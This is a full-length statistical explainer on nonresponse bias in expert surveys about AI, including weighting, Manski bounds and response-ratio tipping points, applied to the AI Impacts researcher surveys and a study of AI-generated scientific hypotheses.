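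The other 45 people in the follow-up haven't answered. If all would have approved, the overall share would be 69%, and if none would have, it would be 24%. A follow-up that gets answers from half of its 90 targets is much less conclusive than one that gets answers from 80. Researchers with little money should therefore pursue a few people persistently instead of sending one more email to everybody. AI Impacts suggests something similar for its own surveys, namely paying some people much more than $50 and measuring how much the results change.

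Researchers can also ask why people declined. In 2024 AI Impacts emailed tens of thousands of people and included a link for giving reasons, which 12 people used. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent what they thought such research would lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down or attention to long-term risks at the expense of present problems. The 95% confidence interval for two out of 12 runs from 2% to 48%, and the 12 were self-selected. A reply such as "no time" is also hard to interpret, since someone more worried about AI might have found the time.

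AI Impacts mentions 10% as a possible share of nonrespondents who declined because of their opinions. It doubts that the share is so high and argues that even 10% would have a small effect. The arithmetic supports this for the median. With a 15% response rate, these objectors would be 8.5% of everyone contacted. If they all gave very low estimates of risk and the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers received, which is still 5%. A yes/no result would change more, with 60% approval falling to 55% if all the objectors disapproved. If a third of the nonrespondents were objectors and the response rate were 5%, it would fall to 41%.

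### Weighting the answers

When one kind of expert answers less often than another, researchers can give more weight to each answer from the less responsive group. In *inverse-probability weighting*, each respondent's weight is one divided by the estimated probability that someone with the same traits would answer.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Approved | Weight | Approvals after weighting |
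|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 400 | 20 | 5% | 14 | 20 | 280 |
| Universities | 600 | 90 | 15% | 36 | 6.67 | 240 |
| Total | 1,000 | 110 | 11% | 50 (45%) | | 520 (52%) |

Each industry respondent represents 20 invited people and each university respondent represents 6.67. Weighting the answers accordingly raises approval from 45% to 52%, a majority.

Weighting reduces precision, because the result now depends heavily on a few people. The statistician Leslie Kish gave a simple formula for the effective sample size:

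effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 12,000, so the 110 answers give an effective sample size of 1,000,000/12,000, or about 83. The margin of error grows from about 9 points to about 11. Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the opinions. If they are related, the true loss of precision can be smaller.

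The correction is also right only if the 20 industry respondents think like the 380 industry specialists who didn't answer. Suppose the university respondents are representative, but enthusiasts in industry were likelier to reply, and the true approval rate there is 50% instead of 70%. The true overall rate is then 44%. The unweighted estimate of 45% was nearly correct by luck, while the weighted estimate of 52% is eight points too high. Adjusting for one trait can increase the error if that trait is not why people didn't respond.

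Weighting is practically useless for a panel of 25. Suppose that researchers invite 100 specialists from industry and 150 from universities, and that 3 and 22 of them answer. Each industry respondent gets a weight of 33.3 and each university respondent a weight of 6.8. By Kish's formula, the 25 answers are about as informative as 14 equally weighted ones, which widens the margin of error around a result of 60% from 19 points to 25. The three industry respondents carry 40% of the total weight, and if one of them changed their answer, the result would move by 13 points. Adding another trait, such as seniority, would probably leave some group with no respondents, which weighting cannot correct.

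With a nominated panel, it can be impossible to estimate how likely each type of expert was to take part. Schwitzgebel's panel of 25 is an example, because there was no list of Dennett scholars with a response rate for each type. With a small panel, it is better to balance the groups while recruiting, by inviting more industry specialists if few have replied, and then to print each member's background beside their ratings.

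### Representativeness indicators

In 2009 Barry Schouten, Fannie Cobben and Jelke Bethlehem proposed summarising all the comparisons of traits in one number, the *R-indicator*:

R = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the estimated response probabilities)

If every invited person is equally likely to answer, the standard deviation is 0 and R is 1. R is lowest, at 0, when half of the people are certain to answer and the other half are certain not to.

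In the example of industry and university specialists, the standard deviation of the response probabilities is 0.049 and R is 0.90. This high value is misleading, because the response rates of the two groups differed threefold and weighting changed which side had the majority. R tends to be high in surveys with low response rates because probabilities close to zero can't be far apart. Suppose that half of a population answers with a probability of 90% and the other half with 30%. Then R is 0.40. If the probabilities are 9% and 3%, R is 0.94, although the two halves make up the same shares of the respondents in both cases.

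Dividing the standard deviation of the response rates by their average fixes this, giving 0.5 in both cases. Multiplying this ratio by the standard deviation of the opinion gives the largest bias that these differences in response could cause. On a yes/no question that divides the population evenly, the largest bias is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percentage points. It occurs if the two halves are the approvers and the disapprovers, who would then make up 75% and 25% of the respondents.

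R also depends on which traits the researchers include. The Minnesota survey's R would be about 0.97 if it were calculated from the physicians' specialties alone. R is nearly always high when the only traits on record barely predict who responds, so it is most useful for comparing surveys that used the same traits, or for following one survey during fieldwork to see whether reminders are making the sample more balanced.

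### The 2026 study of AI hypotheses

Bao and colleagues ran several of these checks on an unusually large scale. For each of 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, they had an AI model extract the scientific puzzle and its background. They then prompted 26 models to propose hypotheses, without giving them the authors' own. They picked the five most distinct proposals for each paper and asked one of its authors to rate each proposal from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and from 1 to 7 for how likely the author would be to pursue it.

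They emailed 112,101 scientists. The subject line read "Suggestions regarding" and then the title of the scientist's preprint. They explained that AI had produced the ideas, estimated that the task would take 15 minutes and asked for an answer within 14 days. The email did not mention payment, but it offered to share the study's results later and described the ideas as a gift that scientists were free to pursue.

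| Stage | Scientists | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Received the invitation | 112,101 | 100% |
| Took part | 6,749 | 6.0% |
| Gave usable ratings | 5,259 | 4.7% |

Participants first had to answer three practice questions correctly. One asked whether it was more probable that regular exercise prevents heart disease or that drinking two litres of soda a day improves memory. Many left at this point. The researchers also excluded people who said they did not remember their paper well, and those who gave identical ratings throughout and finished in under two minutes, when the average was 15. The remaining scientists gave 25,139 sets of ratings, nearly five each. A few may never have received an invitation, since the form allowed for co-authors who got the link from a colleague.

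The researchers knew each invited scientist's field and used publication records to work out their papers and citations per year, the years since their first publication, and the share of their papers that used or studied AI. They found no evidence that respondents and nonrespondents differed on any of these. Unlike in the Minnesota survey, this result is quite informative for the larger fields. If respondents were spread across fields in the same proportions as the preprints, more than 3,000 were biologists and only about 160 were chemists. A difference of 0.05 standard deviations would usually have been detectable among the biologists, but a difference of 0.2 could easily have gone unnoticed among the chemists.

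They also compared the respondents' subjects with those of all the preprints across 117 subtopics and found a correlation of 0.98. This is weaker evidence of a match than it seems, because subtopics differ enormously in size. Neuroscience accounts for 13% of the biology preprints and palaeontology for 0.1%, so only a very unusual sample would make the large subtopics small. Some imbalances remain. For example, cardiovascular medicine accounts for 11.4% of the medical preprints but 7.8% of the medical respondents, a gap probably too big to be chance. But even if cardiovascular researchers rated the hypotheses a full point differently from other medical scientists, their shortage would shift the medical average by less than 0.04 points.

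Finally, Bao and colleagues weighted respondents by the inverse of their estimated probability of answering. They estimated these probabilities separately for each field from the same publication records, and capped the weights so that no one counted for more than a few times the average. They then repeated their main analysis, a regression of scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis on its rated qualities and the scientists' traits. The results barely changed. The effect of a hypothesis's probability of being true went from 0.314 to 0.315, and that of the scientist's citation rank from −0.161 to −0.157.

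The agreement between the weighted and unweighted regressions adds little to the comparison of traits. When respondents and nonrespondents already match on the recorded traits, every respondent's weight is close to 1, so weighting cannot change much. The standard errors also stayed almost the same, which confirms that the weights were nearly equal. The regression describes relationships, such as whether scientists prefer hypotheses they think are likely to be true, so it doesn't test whether the average ratings are right.

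### Attitudes to AI

A scientist's opinion of AI is the trait most likely to have influenced both the decision to answer and the ratings, but nobody had a record of it. Bao and colleagues had direct evidence that it mattered, because after the first emails some scientists who strongly disliked AI sent back inappropriate messages, while some enthusiasts sent praise and proposed working together. The researchers then revised the invitation to ask for views from across the spectrum, including from people who believe that AI produces fake and morally problematic science. This may have brought in more sceptics, but whether they answered as often as enthusiasts remains unknown.

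The closest trait in the records is the share of a scientist's earlier papers that involve AI, but it is a poor substitute. It classes a sociologist who writes critically about AI as highly engaged, and a biologist who uses a chatbot every day but never mentions it in print as unengaged. In the survey, this measure had practically no relation to willingness to pursue the hypotheses after the researchers controlled for other factors, so balancing the sample on it would do little to remove bias from the answers.

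Bao and colleagues list the disclosure as a limitation because they cannot separate what scientists thought of a hypothesis from how they reacted to its origin. For instance, senior scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, although they did not rate them as less novel, feasible or probable. That could reflect a reluctance to take ideas from a machine. The disclosure in the email also gave people a reason to take part or decline before they had seen any hypotheses.

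Average ratings from these questionnaires are less reliable than comparisons between hypotheses rated by the same scientist, because a scientist who dislikes AI can still tell which of five AI hypotheses is the most probable.

Researchers who plan ahead can test for this kind of selection. They could send a random half of the invited experts an email that mentions AI and the other half one that asks for an opinion on "new hypotheses related to your paper". Everyone would learn about the AI before agreeing to rate anything. If the two groups gave different ratings, attitudes to AI would have affected who opened the form. AI Impacts tried something similar on a small scale in 2022, when it varied the logos and affiliations in its invitations. Some versions named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning about extinction from AI. Response rates did not differ systematically,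 but AI Impacts cautions that this was not a careful experiment. Similar response rates also do not guarantee that similar people answered.

A trial comparing two email subject lines needs many invitations. With 2,000 people in each half and a 5% response rate, each version would bring in about 100 answers, and a difference in approval of less than 20 percentage points would often go undetected. People who ignore every survey would be missing from both sets of answers.

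## Testing how much hidden selection would overturn the result

Even when researchers don't know what nonrespondents think, they can calculate how much nonrespondents' opinions would have to differ from respondents' to overturn a conclusion, and then judge whether a difference that large is likely.

### Bounds without assumptions

The most cautious calculation assumes nothing about the people who did not answer. In 1989 the economist Charles Manski pointed out that the share of them who would have said yes must lie between 0% and 100%. If a fraction *r* of the invited experts answered and a share *p* of those said yes, the share among everyone invited lies between:

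*rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*)

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 15% of those invited responded, and 57.8% of them saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The share among everyone invited could therefore be anywhere from 9%, if no nonrespondent held this view, to 94%, if all of them did. The gap between these bounds always equals the share who did not respond.

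*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies the same reasoning to a US election poll. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532, a response rate of about 1.4%. By the usual calculation, Donald Trump had 54.4% of the two-candidate vote, plus or minus 2.5 points. With no assumption about the people who did not respond, the estimate of his share was 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points. Dominitz and Manski also point out that weighting can't narrow these bounds.

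Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, a survey with a response rate below 50% cannot establish what a majority thinks, even if every respondent agrees. A result of 57.8% would need a response rate of at least 87% to establish a majority. The bounds can still support weaker claims. About 1,560 of the AI researchers contacted gave a probability of 5% or more, which is enough to refute the view that nobody who works in AI is worried about such outcomes. AI Impacts reports hearing that view often.

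Some small specialist surveys publish a similar worst case. *Global health education in United States anesthesiology residency programs*, a survey of US training programme directors, uses Bethlehem's formula to estimate its largest possible bias. For a yes/no question with a 15% response rate, that formula can give a maximum bias of 119 percentage points. A percentage can't be off by more than 100 points, so Manski's bounds are more useful in that case.

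### A case the bounds can settle

The bounds are much more informative when the response rate is higher and the claim is further from the result. In the Dennett test, the 25 experts got 50.8% of the answers right, far below the predicted 80%. If every expert who declined would have scored 100%, the average for everyone approached would be 0.508*r* + (1 − *r*), which is below 80% if the response rate *r* is more than about 41%. So if Dennett and Strasser approached no more than 61 people, the average for the whole group would be below 80%, however the others would have scored.

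The finding that the experts beat chance has a similar threshold. If everyone who declined would have got every question wrong, the average would be 0.508*r*, which is above 20% if *r* is more than about 39%. The finding would therefore hold if no more than 63 people were approached. Schwitzgebel and colleagues don't report how many were, though that number could have settled both questions.

Neither threshold accounts for sampling error. They rise to about 50% and 48% when calculated from whichever end of the experts' 95% interval (4.19 to 5.97 out of ten) is less favourable in each case.

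However, both worst cases are very unlikely. If the missing experts would have done at least as well as guessing, the whole group beat chance at any response rate. If they would have averaged no more than nine out of ten, the best score in the panel, the whole group scored below 80% as long as more than about 26% replied. Mild assumptions about the missing experts can therefore support both conclusions even at low response rates.

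### The response ratio

For opinions, the most convenient assumption concerns the *response ratio*, *k*, which is how many times likelier people with one opinion are to answer than people with the opposite opinion. Suppose that a share *t* of all experts approve of some AI outputs, and that approvers are *k* times as likely to reply. Among the respondents, the ratio of approvers to others is then *k* times what it is among all experts:

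*p*/(1 − *p*) = *k* × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Solving for the true share gives:

*t* = (*p*/*k*) / (*p*/*k* + 1 − *p*)

If most respondents approve, *t* falls to 50% when *k* reaches *p*/(1 − *p*), and approvers are then no longer a majority of all experts. This value of *k* is the claim's *tipping point*. For 60% approval it is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. For the 57.8% of AI researchers it is 1.37. At a 15% response rate, that ratio would be reached if 17.3% of the more worried researchers and 12.7% of the others replied.

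The response rate limits how large *k* can be, even though it does not appear in the formula. The AI survey's lower bound of 9% requires that all the worried researchers replied and only 7% of the rest did, which makes *k* about 14. If 80% of the people invited to a survey reply and 60% of those approve, *k* can't exceed about 1.6.

The table applies the formula to four findings that Grace and colleagues report from the same survey. A ratio below 1 means that people with the stated opinion were less likely to reply than others.

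| Opinion | Respondents | True share if *k* = 1/1.5 | True share if *k* = 1.5 | True share if *k* = 2 | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome | 57.8% | 67% | 48% | 41% | 1.37 |
| Good outcomes are likelier than bad ones | 68.3% | 76% | 59% | 52% | 2.15 |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 70% | 78% | 61% | 54% | 2.33 |
| The spread of false information deserves substantial or extreme concern | 86% | 90% | 80% | 75% | 6.14 |

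The same survey can therefore provide strong evidence for some majorities and very little for others. The direction of the bias also matters. If people who worry about AI were more likely to reply, the survey would overstate the first share but probably understate the second.

The wording of a claim can also change its tipping point. In the AAAI questionnaire, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% found them not useful. The claim that most people found them useful fails once the satisfied are 1.17 times as likely to reply as everyone else. The claim that more people found them useful than not holds until the satisfied are 2.67 times as likely to reply as the dissatisfied, because it compares only those two groups.

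### The dispute over a 15% response rate

Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the survey's results posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2024, started an argument about hidden selection. A reader using the name "lilly" objected that many AI researchers seemed unconcerned about the risks, so they might not have opened the survey and would have answered differently if they had. Lilly thought the loaded subject made bias especially likely, and added that medical journals often require response rates above 60% and that at 15% "you really cannot rule this out".

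Roughly 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% probability to extinction or something similarly bad. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher known for his work on training models with human feedback, estimated that the true share would be about 20% if concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer. (The formula gives 18%.) But he called a threefold effect "implausibly large" and said that even a twofold one would surprise him. The invitation described the subject as progress in AI, so he saw no obvious way for opinions about risk to affect so strongly who answered.

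Christiano noted that some groups, such as academics, had been about 1.5 times as likely to respond as others, such as people in industry. He expected selection by opinion to be around that size, so that the 40% "might really be 30% or 50%". For a ratio of 1.5, the formula gives 31% and 50%.

Lilly was right that the response rate alone can't rule out a large bias, since the bounds are 9% and 94%. But a 60% response rate, the journals' minimum, wouldn't rule it out either, because the bounds around 57.8% would still run from 35% to 75%. Lilly's evidence that researchers were unconcerned was also weak. It came from two computer science professors, whose impressions depend on which colleagues they talk to, and lilly acknowledged that others had little reason to be persuaded by it.

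Christiano's approach is better because it makes the disagreement measurable. However, he estimates that worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to answer, and any ratio above 1.37 would overturn the claim that most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The median answer to that question was 5%, and it would fall below 5% at the same point. So if he is right about the size of the bias, the survey establishes neither headline result. It does establish that concern is common, because even if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, 31% of all those contacted would have given a probability of 5% or more. The ratio would have to be about 12 to reduce that share to 10%.

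Christiano also argued that nonresponse distorts comparisons over time less, but this is true only if the response ratio *k* stays the same. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. If *k* fell by a factor of 1.5, the share would drop by that much even if nobody had changed their mind. The $50 reward in 2023 may well have brought in people with less interest in the subject.

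Lilly proposed writing to about 4,000 randomly chosen researchers and paying them $100 each. Christiano, on the other side of the debate, thought this could be a good way to measure the bias. Grace replied that offering $100 the year before had, if anything, lowered the response rate, which Lilly found hard to believe.

### Choosing a plausible ratio

*Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* notes that assumptions such as *k* are based either on subjective guesses or on similar studies. A guess is more useful if the researchers make it before seeing the results and explain their reasons.

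Differences in response rate between groups with known traits are an obvious starting point, but Grace and colleagues compared each group's rate with the average rather than with the rate of everyone outside the group, which understates the differences. If people in industry responded at 61% of the average rate, everyone else was at least 1.6 times as likely to respond, and about twice as likely if industry made up 40% of those contacted. Christiano's figure of 1.5 is therefore somewhat low for this trait.

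A trait with a high response ratio can still have little effect on the result. Suppose that 60% of the invited experts are academics, who are twice as likely to reply as the 40% in industry, and that 55% of the academics and 45% of the industry experts approve of the AI outputs. The true approval rate is 51%, and the rate among respondents is 52.5%. The response ratio for approval is only 1.06, because the two groups' opinions differ only modestly. A ratio of 1.5 or 2 for approval would require a much closer link between opinion and replying.

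Strong interest in the topic could link people's willingness to reply to the answers they give, but it matters only if enough respondents have it. Suppose that the roughly 10% of respondents in the 2023 survey with a particular interest in the subject were three times as likely to reply as others, and that 80% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Correcting for their higher response rate would lower the share of all respondents who gave that answer only from 57.8% to about 56%.

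Researchers who refuse to take part are a greater threat to that majority. If they would all have given less than 5%, and the other nonrespondents would have answered as the respondents did, the majority disappears once they make up 16% of nonrespondents. AI Impacts doubts that they make up even 10%, though its evidence is thin.

Surveys with a known true answer provide another benchmark. The large US survey overestimated vaccination by 17 percentage points, which implies a ratio of about 2 if the true share was near half, although nonresponse may not have caused the whole error. Following up with nonrespondents gives the most direct evidence. In the earlier example, 60% of respondents approved and a follow-up lowered the estimate to 42%, which implies a ratio of 2.1.

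For a paid survey with a vague invitation, it seems reasonable to test ratios up to 1.5 in either direction. An unpaid questionnaire whose invitation mentions AI in the subject line gives people more reason to reply or refuse because of their opinions, so testing ratios up to 2 or 3 is safer. The ratio is easier to judge when converted into response rates. If experts are evenly divided and 5% of them reply, a ratio of 2 means that 6.7% of one side replied and 3.3% of the other. Few researchers who have sent such emails would confidently rule out that difference.

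### Reporting a range that includes sampling error

After choosing a range for *k*, researchers can apply the formula to both ends of the confidence interval instead of to the single result. They divide the odds at the lower end by the largest plausible *k* and the odds at the upper end by the smallest. The table shows the results, with *k* from 1/1.5 to 1.5, for a panel of 25 experts, 15 of whom approve, and for the AI survey, where 2,704 people answered the question about extreme outcomes.

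| Survey | Result | Sampling error only | Selection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 experts | 60% | 41–77% | 50–69% | 31–83% |
| 2,704 AI researchers | 57.8% | 56–60% | 48–67% | 46–69% |

Sampling error is the larger problem for the small panel, while selection is the larger problem for the large survey. A report could state the small panel's result as "60% of respondents approved, but allowing for chance and for moderate selection by opinion, approval among all experts could be from 31% to 83%".

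Tipping points should also include sampling error. Using the lower end of the confidence interval reduces the tipping point for the AI survey's majority from 1.37 to 1.27. On the robot question in the Dennett test, 20 of the 25 experts missed Dennett's answer, which gives a tipping point of 4 for the claim that most experts would miss it. The lower end of the interval is 61%, which reduces the tipping point to about 1.6. If all 25 members of a panel agree, the tipping point is infinite without sampling error and about 6 with it.

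Dominitz and Manski propose a different way to combine the two kinds of error, the *total margin of error*. It is the square root of the largest possible sum of the variance and the squared bias, given the assumptions about nonrespondents. In the election poll, if support for Trump was 0 to 10 points lower among nonrespondents than among respondents, his estimated share falls from 54.4% to 49.5%, with a total margin of error of 5.1 points. This is not a 95% interval, because it includes only one standard error of sampling error, while a 95% interval includes almost two.

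### More formal indices

Statisticians have also developed measures for surveys in which the chance of answering depends on the answer itself. Rebecca Andridge, Roderick Little, Brady West and colleagues predict each person's opinion from facts known about everyone invited, such as seniority and field, and call the prediction a *proxy*. Any gap between respondents' average proxy and the average for all invited experts gives a clue to how far respondents' opinions differ from those of the whole group.

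The size of the bias then depends on a number *φ* between 0 and 1 that nobody can estimate from the survey. At 0, the chance of answering depends only on the known traits, and at 1 it depends only on the opinion. With *d* for the difference in the average proxy and *ρ* for the correlation between proxy and opinion among respondents, the estimated bias in an average rating is:

bias = *d* × (*φ* + (1 − *φ*)*ρ*) / (*φρ* + 1 − *φ*)

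Both *d* and the bias are in standard deviations. If *d* is 0.1 and *ρ* is 0.4, the bias is 0.04 when *φ* = 0, 0.1 when *φ* = 0.5, and 0.25 when *φ* = 1. Researchers can report all three bias values to show how much the result depends on the assumed value of *φ*.

*Assessing Selection Bias in Regression Coefficients Estimated from Non-Probability Samples* (2020) extends this approach to regressions. The extension requires the averages, variances and covariances of the known traits in the whole population, which few studies of AI outputs could supply. *Formulating the Proxy Pattern-Mixture Model as a Selection Model* (2024) restates the method in terms of how a person's chance of answering depends on their opinion. This version is closer to the response ratio and easier to discuss with people who know the field. Researchers have used these methods on pre-election polls and vaccination surveys.

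The indices depend on good proxies. If *ρ* is 0.1 instead of 0.4, the bias in the example at *φ* = 1 rises to one standard deviation, so small errors in measuring *d* have large effects. If respondents and nonrespondents match on every known trait, *d* and the estimated bias are both zero, whatever *φ* is. An index built on the publication records that Bao and colleagues used would therefore give an estimated bias close to zero, even though those records contain very little about attitudes to AI. The response ratio needs no proxy, so one could still use it to calculate how their average ratings could change if scientists who dislike AI had replied less often.
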